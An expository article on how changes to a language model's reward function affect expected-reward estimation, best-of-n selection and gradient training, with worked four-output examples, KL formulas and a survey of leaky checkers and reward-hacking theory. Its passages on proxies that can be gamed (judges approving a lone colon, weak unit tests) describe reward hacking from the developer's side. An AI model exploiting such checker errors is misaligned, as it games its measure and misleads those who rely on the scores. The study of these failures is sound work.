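# How estimation, best-of-n selection and gradient training respond to changes in a language model's reward function

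## A fixed reward function and three ways of optimising against it

A reward function is a fixed rule, or a separate trained model, that assigns a number to every pair of prompt and output, with a higher number meaning a better output. Developers can use such functions in three ways to make language models more helpful, more accurate or better at writing code that runs. They can measure the average score of several candidate models and keep the best one. They can draw several outputs from a single model and return only the highest-scoring one. Or they can adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A change in the reward function can greatly change the result of one of these procedures and leave another's unchanged.

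### Language models and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to one. Outputs are made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model gives a probability to each possible next token based on the prompt and everything written so far, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To produce an answer, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, and many possible outputs are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. The starting model, also called the reference model, is the language model before any optimisation against the reward.

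A separate reward function, or scorer, assigns a reward to each output. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as requiring only that, for a fixed prompt, outputs with higher rewards be preferable to those with lower rewards. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

Many reward functions come from human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual route. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often far easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and fit the result to the annotators' choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the choices to the rewards r of the two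 outputs y₁ and y₂ for a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, annotators should pick the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. The formula uses only this difference, so adding five points to the reward of every output for a prompt would not change how well the rewards fit the data.

Other rewards come from automatic checks, which typically give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts these checks by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference. Execution-based checkers run the output, for instance a program against unit tests. Model-based checkers use another language model to make the comparison.

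### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

The true reward measures what is wanted, and the proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that a procedure actually optimises. The two clearly differ for conversation. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that "we do not have a universally good reward function for chatbots", and that even a well-trained reward model at best correlates with how users fare. He separates this problem from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the proxy is not quite the right measure, even though the model may get better at earning it on new prompts too.

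Gupta and Joshi present evidence that automatic checks can be gamed, though they mention an earlier survey that presented such checks as almost immune because a model cannot trick a compiler. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the reference says "1/2". In one audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. In programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

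Even a checker without bugs can measure the wrong thing. A formal proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement captures the intended problem. An answer checker will reward a right answer that rests on faulty steps, even though that answer should get no reward if the goal is valid reasoning.

Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy reward plus an error that varies from output to output. The error's average size over a test set matters less than its size on the outputs that optimisation favours, which may be rare in the test set or missing from it. Measuring the error on those outputs directly is expensive because it requires human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller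 proxies on its labels, so that they could compute both rewards for any output. Their "true" reward is also a model, so such experiments show how proxies fail relative to that model, not relative to people.

### Expected reward and KL divergence

The expected reward of a model π on a prompt x is the average reward of its outputs, weighted by how likely the model is to produce them:

E[r] = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all outputs y

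For a set of prompts, one averages this quantity over the prompts as well.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one output distribution has moved from another. For an optimised model π and a starting model p it is

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / p(y|x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If a model always returns an output to which the starting model gave probability one half, it has moved ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the starting model gave that output a probability of one in a thousand, the distance is about 6.9 nats. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, not whether it has improved. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

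### The three procedures

To estimate a model's expected reward, we sample outputs from it, score them and take the mean. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, averaged the rewards of ten outputs per prompt from each model they had trained, to report how training had gone. Estimation becomes optimisation only when somebody uses the result to choose among candidates, which may be different models or different checkpoints (saved versions) of one model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made this kind of choice when they reported, for each training set-up, the checkpoint with the best average score on nine sets of tasks, although they used test results rather than the training reward.

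Best-of-n sampling selects outputs rather than models. It draws n outputs for the same prompt from one model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of outputs that reach the user without changing the model's parameters, because the user sees only the highest-scoring output. The method needs no training and works with almost any model, but it needs the scorer for every prompt. Each answer also requires n generations, and the gains diminish as n grows. Malik and colleagues used n = 16, while Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 in one experiment.

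Gradient training changes the model's parameters. In policy gradient methods, the program samples outputs from the current model, scores them and computes each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make outputs with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the cycle with the updated model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two widely used variants. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, so that training maximises E[r] − β · KL(π‖p), where π is the model being trained, p is the starting model and β controls how strongly divergence from p is penalised. After training, the model can answer without the scorer.

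### Kinds of change in a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies changes to a reward function by what they leave unchanged. If a change to the reward doesn't affect something computed from it, such as a ranking or an optimal policy, that result is invariant to the change. Two reward functions that give the same result are equivalent for that purpose. The same test applies to estimation, best-of-n sampling and gradient training, and the following changes cover most of what happens to rewards in practice.

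| Change | New reward | Ranking of outputs for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added per prompt | r + c, with c the same for all outputs to that prompt | kept |
| Rescaling | k · r, with k above zero | kept |
| Order-preserving reshaping | g(r), with g strictly increasing | kept |
| Reordering | at least two outputs trade places | changed |
| Error on rare outputs | r, except on outputs the model seldom produces | kept or changed |
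| Random noise | r + z, with z drawn afresh at each scoring | varies between scorings |
| Added second term | r + λ · s, with s another score | kept or changed |

The categories overlap. The mildest change is adding a constant, which researchers do routinely. Gao and colleagues, for example, shifted each reward model so that the starting model's average reward was zero. Skalse and colleagues work with agents that act over many steps, where the corresponding change is potential shaping, which adds to each reward a difference between a function's values at successive states. If a whole output counts as a single step that ends the episode, potential shaping adds only a constant for each prompt.

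Order-preserving changes include shifts and rescalings, but also much more drastic changes, such as stretching the gap between the two best outputs a hundredfold or squeezing all rewards into a narrow band. Razin and colleagues deliberately built a squeezed reward. They took their stand-in for the true reward and shrank the gaps between outputs while keeping every ranking, so its ranking accuracy (the share of output pairs that a proxy orders as the true reward does) stayed at 100%. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, such a change preserves the reward's ordinal information but destroys some of its cardinal information, which concerns the size of the gaps. Reordering can be numerically tiny by comparison, since a very small change can swap two outputs with nearly equal rewards.

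Errors on rare outputs should be treated separately because ordinary testing tends to miss them. For example, a judge that approves an answer consisting only of a colon may look reliable until a model gives that answer.

Random noise is easy to confuse with a fixed error. If a scorer's output flips at random, independently each time, the errors tend to average out over many scorings. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* stresses that a weak set of unit tests is different, because the same wrong program passes the same tests on every attempt. This error is part of the reward function, so repeated scoring doesn't remove it.

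A second term in the reward function usually encodes an additional goal. Liu and colleagues discuss subtracting λ times the reward model's uncertainty, which penalises outputs whose scores are least trustworthy. Whether this changes the ranking of outputs depends on λ and on how much the uncertainty differs between them.

### Four outputs and two edits

A small example makes it possible to follow these changes by hand. Suppose that a model has only four possible outputs for one prompt.

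| Output | Probability | Original reward | Reward after edit 1 | Reward after edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 30 | 1.9 |

Edit 1 raises the reward of D, which the model produces once in twenty attempts, from 3 to 30. D already had the highest reward, so the order stays the same. Edit 2 lowers the reward of D from 3 to 1.9, a much smaller change, but it puts C above D. Which of these edits can change a choice between models based on their estimated rewards, which can change the output that best-of-n returns, and which can change a gradient step?

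The question matters in practice because developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues tested how well such scores predict results in use. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the score gave only a rough signal at the low end, and high-scoring reward models often failed to help when they came from a different model lineage than the model being trained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the PPO sample is much smaller and a mismatch of lineage is different from a difference between procedures.

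There is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that for long outputs best-of-n comes close to the best possible result of training under a KL limit, if tokens are independent and rewards add up token by token. Tokens from real language models are not independent, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the case in which tokens form a Markov chain, so that each depends on what came just before.

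One view, which draws on the theorem of Yang and colleagues, is that the procedures are interchangeable once they aim at the same distribution. If that is right, a reward function that is good for one procedure is good for the others, and a developer can judge it before choosing how to optimise it.

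## Estimating expected reward and choosing by the estimate

Nobody can compute the expected reward of a real language model exactly, because the sum runs over far too many outputs. The estimate from m sampled outputs y₁, …, yₘ is their mean reward:

r̄ = (1/m) · Σ r(x, yᵢ)

This sample mean is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals E[r]. A single estimate is typically off by about one standard error, s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the sampled rewards. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many outputs.

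With several prompts, luck enters twice: in which prompts the test contains and in which outputs the model happens to give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With n prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the overall mean is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the outputs, not the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where scores are pass/fail and the prompts' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one output per prompt to four halves the total variance, and sampling more can never remove more than two thirds of it. The usual formula can also understate the standard error when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it gave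 a standard error of 0.44 points, while a formula that accounts for the grouping gave 1.34.

### Keeping the candidate with the highest estimate

Miller recommends giving all candidates the same questions when using this estimate to choose among checkpoints, prompts or training settings, and analysing the difference in reward on each question. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, and taking the difference removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

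Small gaps between models' scores can easily be noise. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so he could not use paired differences, which would probably have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

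Choosing the maximum also biases the winner's estimate, even though each candidate's own estimate is unbiased. The candidate that comes out on top is more likely than the others to have had good luck, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for a fresh selection set as

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54. If their measured scores have a standard deviation of one point and half of the variance is noise, the winner's score is about 0.77 points too high on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that one leaderboard score is inflated by 0.9 percentage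 points.

Evaluating the winner again on data that were not used to choose it corrects for luck in the original estimate, but not for errors in the reward function. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends such a re-evaluation when selecting prompts.

### How a change in the reward moves the estimate

Suppose that somebody adds a change δ(x, y) to the reward of each output. Expected reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is linear in them:

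E[r + δ] = E[r] + E[δ]

When the reward function changes, the expected reward changes by the average change in reward over the model's outputs, weighted by their probabilities. In the four-output example, the expected reward starts at 0.30 · 1 + 0.15 · 2 + 0.05 · 3 = 0.75. Edit 1 adds 27 to the reward of D, which has probability 0.05, so the expected reward rises by 1.35 to 2.10. Edit 2 subtracts 1.1 from D's original reward, so the expected reward falls by 0.055 to 0.695. Edit 1 preserves the ranking of the outputs and edit 2 swaps C and D, but the ranking does not affect either result.

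Linearity also limits the effect of a rare error. An error of 27 points on an output the model gives once in a million attempts changes the expected reward by 0.000027. A small error on every output can matter more, unless it is the same for all candidates.

A developer who has stored a model's outputs can estimate the effect of a new reward function by rescoring them instead of generating new ones, because the model's probabilities have not changed. However, the stored outputs may not include the ones whose rewards changed. Twenty samples from the example model include no D with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When that happens, rescoring under edit 1 gives the same estimate as before.

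Edit 1 also makes the estimate much noisier. It raises the standard deviation of the reward from about 0.89 to 6.4, so keeping the same standard error would take about 53 times as many samples. A developer may not notice the problem, because a set of twenty outputs without D has a mean reward of about 0.63 and a calculated standard error typically near 0.17. That estimate looks fairly precise, but the true expected reward is 2.10, more than three times as large.

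### Which changes alter the choice between models

A choice between two models π₁ and π₂ depends only on the difference between their expected rewards:

Σ [π₁(y|x) − π₂(y|x)] · r(x, y)

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change this difference, because the bracketed terms sum to zero. Multiplying all rewards by a positive k multiplies the difference by k and keeps its sign. The same holds for estimates from a finite sample, provided that all candidates answer the same prompts in the same proportions. The factor k must also be the same for every prompt, or the sign can change. For example, if one model leads by 1 on the first prompt and trails by 2 on the second, tripling the rewards for the first prompt alone turns its overall deficit into a lead. If a scorer's numbers are meaningful only as a ranking within each prompt, the average over prompts therefore depends on an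 arbitrary scale.

A change to the reward that preserves the order of outputs can still reverse the choice between models, even for a single prompt. Suppose one model always gives C and another gives A or D equally often. Under the original reward, the first model has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1.5. Edit 1 keeps every output's rank, but the second model now has the higher expected reward, 15 against 2. The choice reverses once the reward of D exceeds 4. Edit 2 doesn't affect this choice, but it would reverse the choice between a model that always gives C and one that always gives D.

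Some choices between models stay the same under every order-preserving change to the reward. If, for each output in the ranking, one model is at least as likely as the other to produce something ranked that high or higher, then its expected reward is at least as high under any reward with that ranking. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. Neither model in the example meets it, because the second sometimes produces A and sometimes D, while the first produces neither. With pass/fail rewards, no order-preserving change affects the choice, because it only shifts and rescales the two values.

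### When two rewards never disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. They prove that, for the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards produce the same ranking of policies or one of them gives every policy the same expected value.

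For a single prompt with finitely many outputs, two non-constant rewards rank all models the same way by expected reward only if one is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. Subtracting from each reward its plain average over the outputs gives two nonzero vectors, u₁ and u₂. Moving from one model to another changes the output probabilities by a vector v whose entries sum to zero, and changes the two expected rewards by u₁·v and u₂·v. If the rewards are not shifted and positively rescaled copies of each other, u₁ and u₂ point in different directions, and v = u₁/|u₁| − u₂/|u₂| increases the first expected reward and decreases the second. A small step in this direction is possible from any model that gives every output some probability, so the two rewards rank the models before and after the step differently.

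Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best proxy reward. But a developer who compares eight checkpoints is choosing from a finite set, and the conclusion is different for finite sets. For every reward function, there is another non-trivial one that adds or removes ties in the ranking of the policies but never reverses a strict preference.

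In their example, a cleaning robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, and the proxy reward ignores the kitchen. If the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. If it can act at random, they sometimes do. Cleaning only the attic in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest earns 0.6 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

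The theorem establishes that a bad comparison exists, but a developer who picks a model by a proxy may not encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises unhackability as too restrictive a standard for a reasonable proxy, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. When a developer chooses among a few candidates, the proxy can favour the wrong one only if its errors differ between those candidates by more than the gap in their expected rewards.

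### Reusing outputs for a different model

Rescoring handles a new reward. A new model is harder, because it gives the stored outputs different probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each output y drawn from an old model p by w(y) = π(y|x)/p(y|x), where π is the new model:

(1/m) · Σ w(yᵢ) · r(x, yᵢ)

The probability p cancels when we average over draws from p, so the estimate is unbiased as long as p can produce everything that π can. An estimate from a small sample can still be far off. Suppose that p is the example model and π always gives D. Each D in the sample gets a weight of 20 and every other output gets zero. In 36% of samples of twenty, there is no D and the estimate is 0, although the true value under the original reward is 3.

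*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL(π‖p)), provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under π. Substantially more samples than this are enough, but substantially fewer are not enough in general. The formula gives 20 samples in the example, about 22,000 at a divergence of 10 nats, and about 485 million at 20 nats.

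Language models reach such distances easily because an output's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is about 21,000. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with output length, and this growth also causes problems for gradient training on outputs from an earlier version of the model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the ratios between a model's first-turn and second-turn answers to AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and judged it infeasible to weight whole answers.

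A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/(m · Σw²), which *PipelineRL* (2025) uses to track how well old samples still represent the current model. It equals 1 if the old and current models are the same and approaches 1/m if a single output has nearly all the weight. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate. When the models differ a lot, the reliable solution is to sample from the current model.

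### Estimating best-of-n from one pool

There is one important case in which old samples serve a different output distribution well. To find the expected reward of best-of-n, the obvious method is to draw n outputs, keep the winner's score and repeat. This uses n generations for each number it averages, and none of them helps with another value of n. Nakano and colleagues describe a better estimator in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), which OpenAI also explains in a post titled *Measuring Goodhart's law*. It separates the reward that selects the output from the reward that evaluates it:

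1. Draw a pool of N outputs for the prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest.
2. Sort them from worst to best by the selecting reward.
3. Consider every possible subset of n outputs. The output at rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it.
4. Give that output the share of subsets that it wins, C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), as its weight. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
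5. Multiply each weight by the output's evaluating reward, and add up the results.

There is no need to list the subsets, since the formula counts them. For a pool of four, the weights are:

| Rank by selecting reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (best) | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

At n = 1 the estimator is the ordinary sample mean. It is unbiased for every n because each subset is a set of n independent draws from the model. *OrderGrad* (2026) proves this step in general form. Resampling from the pool with replacement would tend to make the estimated maximum too low, because duplicates leave fewer distinct outputs in each draw. Even without replacement, the subsets overlap, and when n is close to N the estimate depends on only a few top outputs, so a pool much larger than n is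 safer.

When rewards are pass/fail and the same check is used to select and evaluate outputs, the estimator gives the share of subsets that contain at least one passing output, a measure called pass@k. When the judge is noisy, the highest score is likely to be inflated by luck. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) shows that an unbiased evaluation then requires scoring the selected output again, independently.

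Nakano and colleagues evaluated with a second reward model trained on separate data. Their estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected the estimates to become too optimistic at large n because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator to track both proxy and "true" reward at every intermediate n.

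The reward used for selection affects this calculation only through how it ranks the responses. Suppose a pool of four contains A, B, C and D once each, and we evaluate with the original reward. Selecting the better response in each pair by the original reward gives an estimate of 1/6 · 1 + 2/6 · 2 + 3/6 · 3, or about 2.33. Selecting by edit 1 gives the same estimate because each response keeps the same weight. Selecting by edit 2 ranks C highest and lowers the estimate to about 2.17.

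## Selecting the best of n sampled outputs

Best-of-n returns an output only when nothing drawn alongside it scores higher. The chance of that depends on how often the starting model produces something better. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for the case in which no two outputs have the same reward. For an output y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the starting model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all n of them score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. In some of those cases all n score strictly lower, which means that y is not among them, and this happens with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. In the remaining cases best-of-n returns y:

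Pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For the four-output example and n = 4, the formula gives:

| Output | F | F⁴ | Probability under best-of-4 | The same after edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.4096 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8145 | 0.405 | 0.478 |
| D | 1.00 | 1 | 0.186 | 0.112 |

This calculation uses the reward only in the comparisons "no higher" and "strictly lower". An order-preserving change leaves these comparisons, and therefore the whole distribution, unchanged. Best-of-n even selects the same output from any given set of n draws before and after the change. Edit 1 therefore has no effect. Edit 2 puts D below C, so F becomes 0.85 for D and 1 for C, and best-of-4 returns D much less often. In estimation, by contrast, edit 1 had by far the larger effect.

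An order-preserving change to the reward can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the selection, because an output competes only with other outputs for the same prompt. This suits rewards that come from human preferences. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue that preference judgements determine a reward only up to an order-preserving change. They therefore measure success by the win rate, the chance that an output beats a fresh draw from the starting model, rather than by expected reward. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1), because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, preference data also carry information about the size of the gaps between rewards, which best-of-n ignores.

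### Ties and right-or-wrong rewards

The invariance requires a strictly increasing change. Suppose a developer caps all rewards at 2, so C and D tie, and the program picks at random among tied winners. C or D wins with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.590. C and D split this probability 3 to 1, as in the starting model, so C's probability of winning rises to 0.443 and D's falls to 0.148.

Rounding also creates ties, but these are usually harmless. The reward models in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* stored their scores in a 16-bit number format. In a pool of 960 outputs for one prompt, only 6 to 40% of the scores were distinct on average, depending on the set-up. For n of 80 or more, these ties lowered the average percentile of the selected output by at most about 0.001.

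With a pass/fail reward, all passing outputs tie. If the starting model passes with probability q, best-of-n returns a passing output with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so a model that passes 1% of the time reaches 63% at n = 100. But selection doesn't change the mix of passing outputs. If 30% of the starting model's passing outputs reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so will 30% of the passing outputs that best-of-n returns, for any n. Raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 100 doesn't change this mix either. To favor some passing outputs over others, a developer has to break the ties with another criterion, such as length, which then becomes part of the reward.

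### How far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model has a simple formula when outputs are so numerous that repeats and ties practically never occur. Give each output its percentile u in the starting model's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u there is −1/n, which gives

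KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 3.17 nats at n = 64. Best-of-n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the starting model's outputs, which would give a KL divergence of ln n nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound can be loose. If a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1, best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is always less than double its original probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

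The formula is wrong here because it treats every draw as a distinct point on the percentile scale. An output with probability one half covers half the scale, so receiving it reveals only that the winning draw fell somewhere in that half. Averaging the density over that range either lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged. In the four-output example, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.57 nats instead of 0.64. It cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats, for any n, because the top output has probability 0.05. Outputs with equal rewards count as a single output in this calculation. Under a pass/fail reward, best-of-n therefore approaches the starting model conditioned on passing as n grows. The divergence of that limit is ln(1/q), where q is the probability of passing, so if one output in five passes, the divergence cannot exceed 1.61 nats.

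The formula is nearly exact for long outputs. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.00001 nats for n = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁹. For short factual answers, the formula can be clearly too high. Beirami and colleagues found this at n of about 20 when they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a few hand-picked prompts, including a question about the capital of France. Their reward was the model's own log-probability of the response, which makes the gap especially large because the most likely output gets the highest reward. In published comparisons that use the formula, including those of Gao and colleagues, the error makes best-of-n look worse than it is, because it gained its reward at a smaller divergence than the graphs show.

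### Which part of the ranking counts

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ also shows where in the ranking a scorer has to be right. At n = 1, every part of the ranking has the same weight. At n = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *Whether or Where?*). Even at n = 16, best-of-n returns an output from the worse half of the distribution only once in 65,536 queries on average, so shuffling the ranking within that half would almost never change the output a user sees.

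Edit 2 reorders the top of the ranking, and its effect grows quickly with n:

| n | C, original reward | C, after edit 2 | D, original reward | D, after edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.478 | 0.186 | 0.112 |
| 16 | 0.412 | 0.926 | 0.560 | 0.046 |
| 64 | 0.038 | over 0.999 | 0.962 | under 0.001 |

The swap lowers the selected output's score under the original reward by 0.07 points at n = 4 and 0.51 points at n = 16. At n = 64, the program almost always has both C and D to choose from, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which of them the scorer ranks higher.

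Errors in how a scorer orders the highest-scored outputs can go undetected at small n. *Whether or Where?* shows that if two scorers differ only in how they order the top fraction δ of outputs, their average results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the true reward, because that is how often best-of-n returns an output from the top fraction. For the top thousandth, the limit is 1.6% of the range at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. A test at n = 16 is therefore weak evidence of how the same scorer will behave at n = 1,000, where overrated outputs in the top thousandth would determine most of the results. Ranking accuracy averaged over all pairs can also miss these errors, since most pairs lie outside the top fraction.

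### Adding two rewards

The invariance holds for the final score, which the program uses to rank the outputs, but not for the parts a developer combines to make that score. Suppose the example has a second reward s, for instance for safety, which gives 2 to C and 0 to the other outputs, and best-of-n selects by the sum of the two rewards.

| Output | r | s | r + s | r after edit 1, plus s | r + s/4 |
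|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 3 |

C has the highest plain sum of r and s. Edit 1 keeps the order of r and had no effect on selection when r was used alone. When r is added to s, the same edit moves D to first place and raises D's probability under best-of-4 from 0.112 to 0.186. Dividing s by four, which keeps the order of s, has the same effect.

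The sum ranks C above D exactly when C's lead in s is larger than D's lead in r. An order-preserving change to either reward can alter the size of these leads and so reverse the ranking. The changes that are always safe are adding a constant to either reward for a prompt and multiplying both rewards by the same positive factor. An order-preserving change can only affect the ranking of two outputs when each leads on one reward, because an output that beats another on both still does so after the change.

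When a developer adds two rewards together, a difference in scale alone can accidentally determine the trade-off between them. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, the rewards for a single prompt typically had a standard deviation between 0.63 and 0.97 under two of the reward models, and between 0.005 and 0.010 under a third. If a developer added the third model's reward to one of the others without rescaling, it would hardly affect which output was selected. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar failure in gradient training, where one of two combined rewards had roughly ten times as much effect on the updates as the other, and accuracy fell.

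Developers can also reshape rewards before adding them, for a better trade-off. A plain sum lets a very high score on one reward offset a very low score on another, which *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) treats as a safety problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One output beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each property. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. An output's Bradley–Terry reward relative to the reference answer is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability of beating that answer. The two outputs therefore tie at 4.39, since the first scores 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60.

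Wang and colleagues replace each reward with ln p before adding them. The sums become −0.21 and −0.81, so best-of-n selects the balanced output. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the new sum is the logarithm of the probability that the output beats the reference on both.

They tested this on best-of-n with n up to 191, using a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward. Selecting by the reshaped sum returned outputs that beat the starting model's median on both properties more often than selecting by the best weighted sum of raw rewards. Reshaping a single reward cannot change which output is selected, because ln p rises strictly with the reward, so the improvement came entirely from how the two rewards combined. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the two rewards judged the outputs, so the result is weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

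A developer could restore the invariance to reshaping by converting each reward to its percentile among the starting model's outputs before adding the rewards. But how much helpfulness is traded for a given gain in safety would then depend on which outputs the starting model happens to produce, and that dependence seems hard to justify.

### Cost and reach

Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, so a new reward function takes effect with the next query. Once a developer repairs a bug in a checker, the bug no longer affects selection, at least among outputs that the repaired checker scores correctly. However, the system must generate n outputs for every answer for as long as it is in use. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch avoid this by training a model to imitate the output of best-of-n, but later changes to the scorer do not affect that model.

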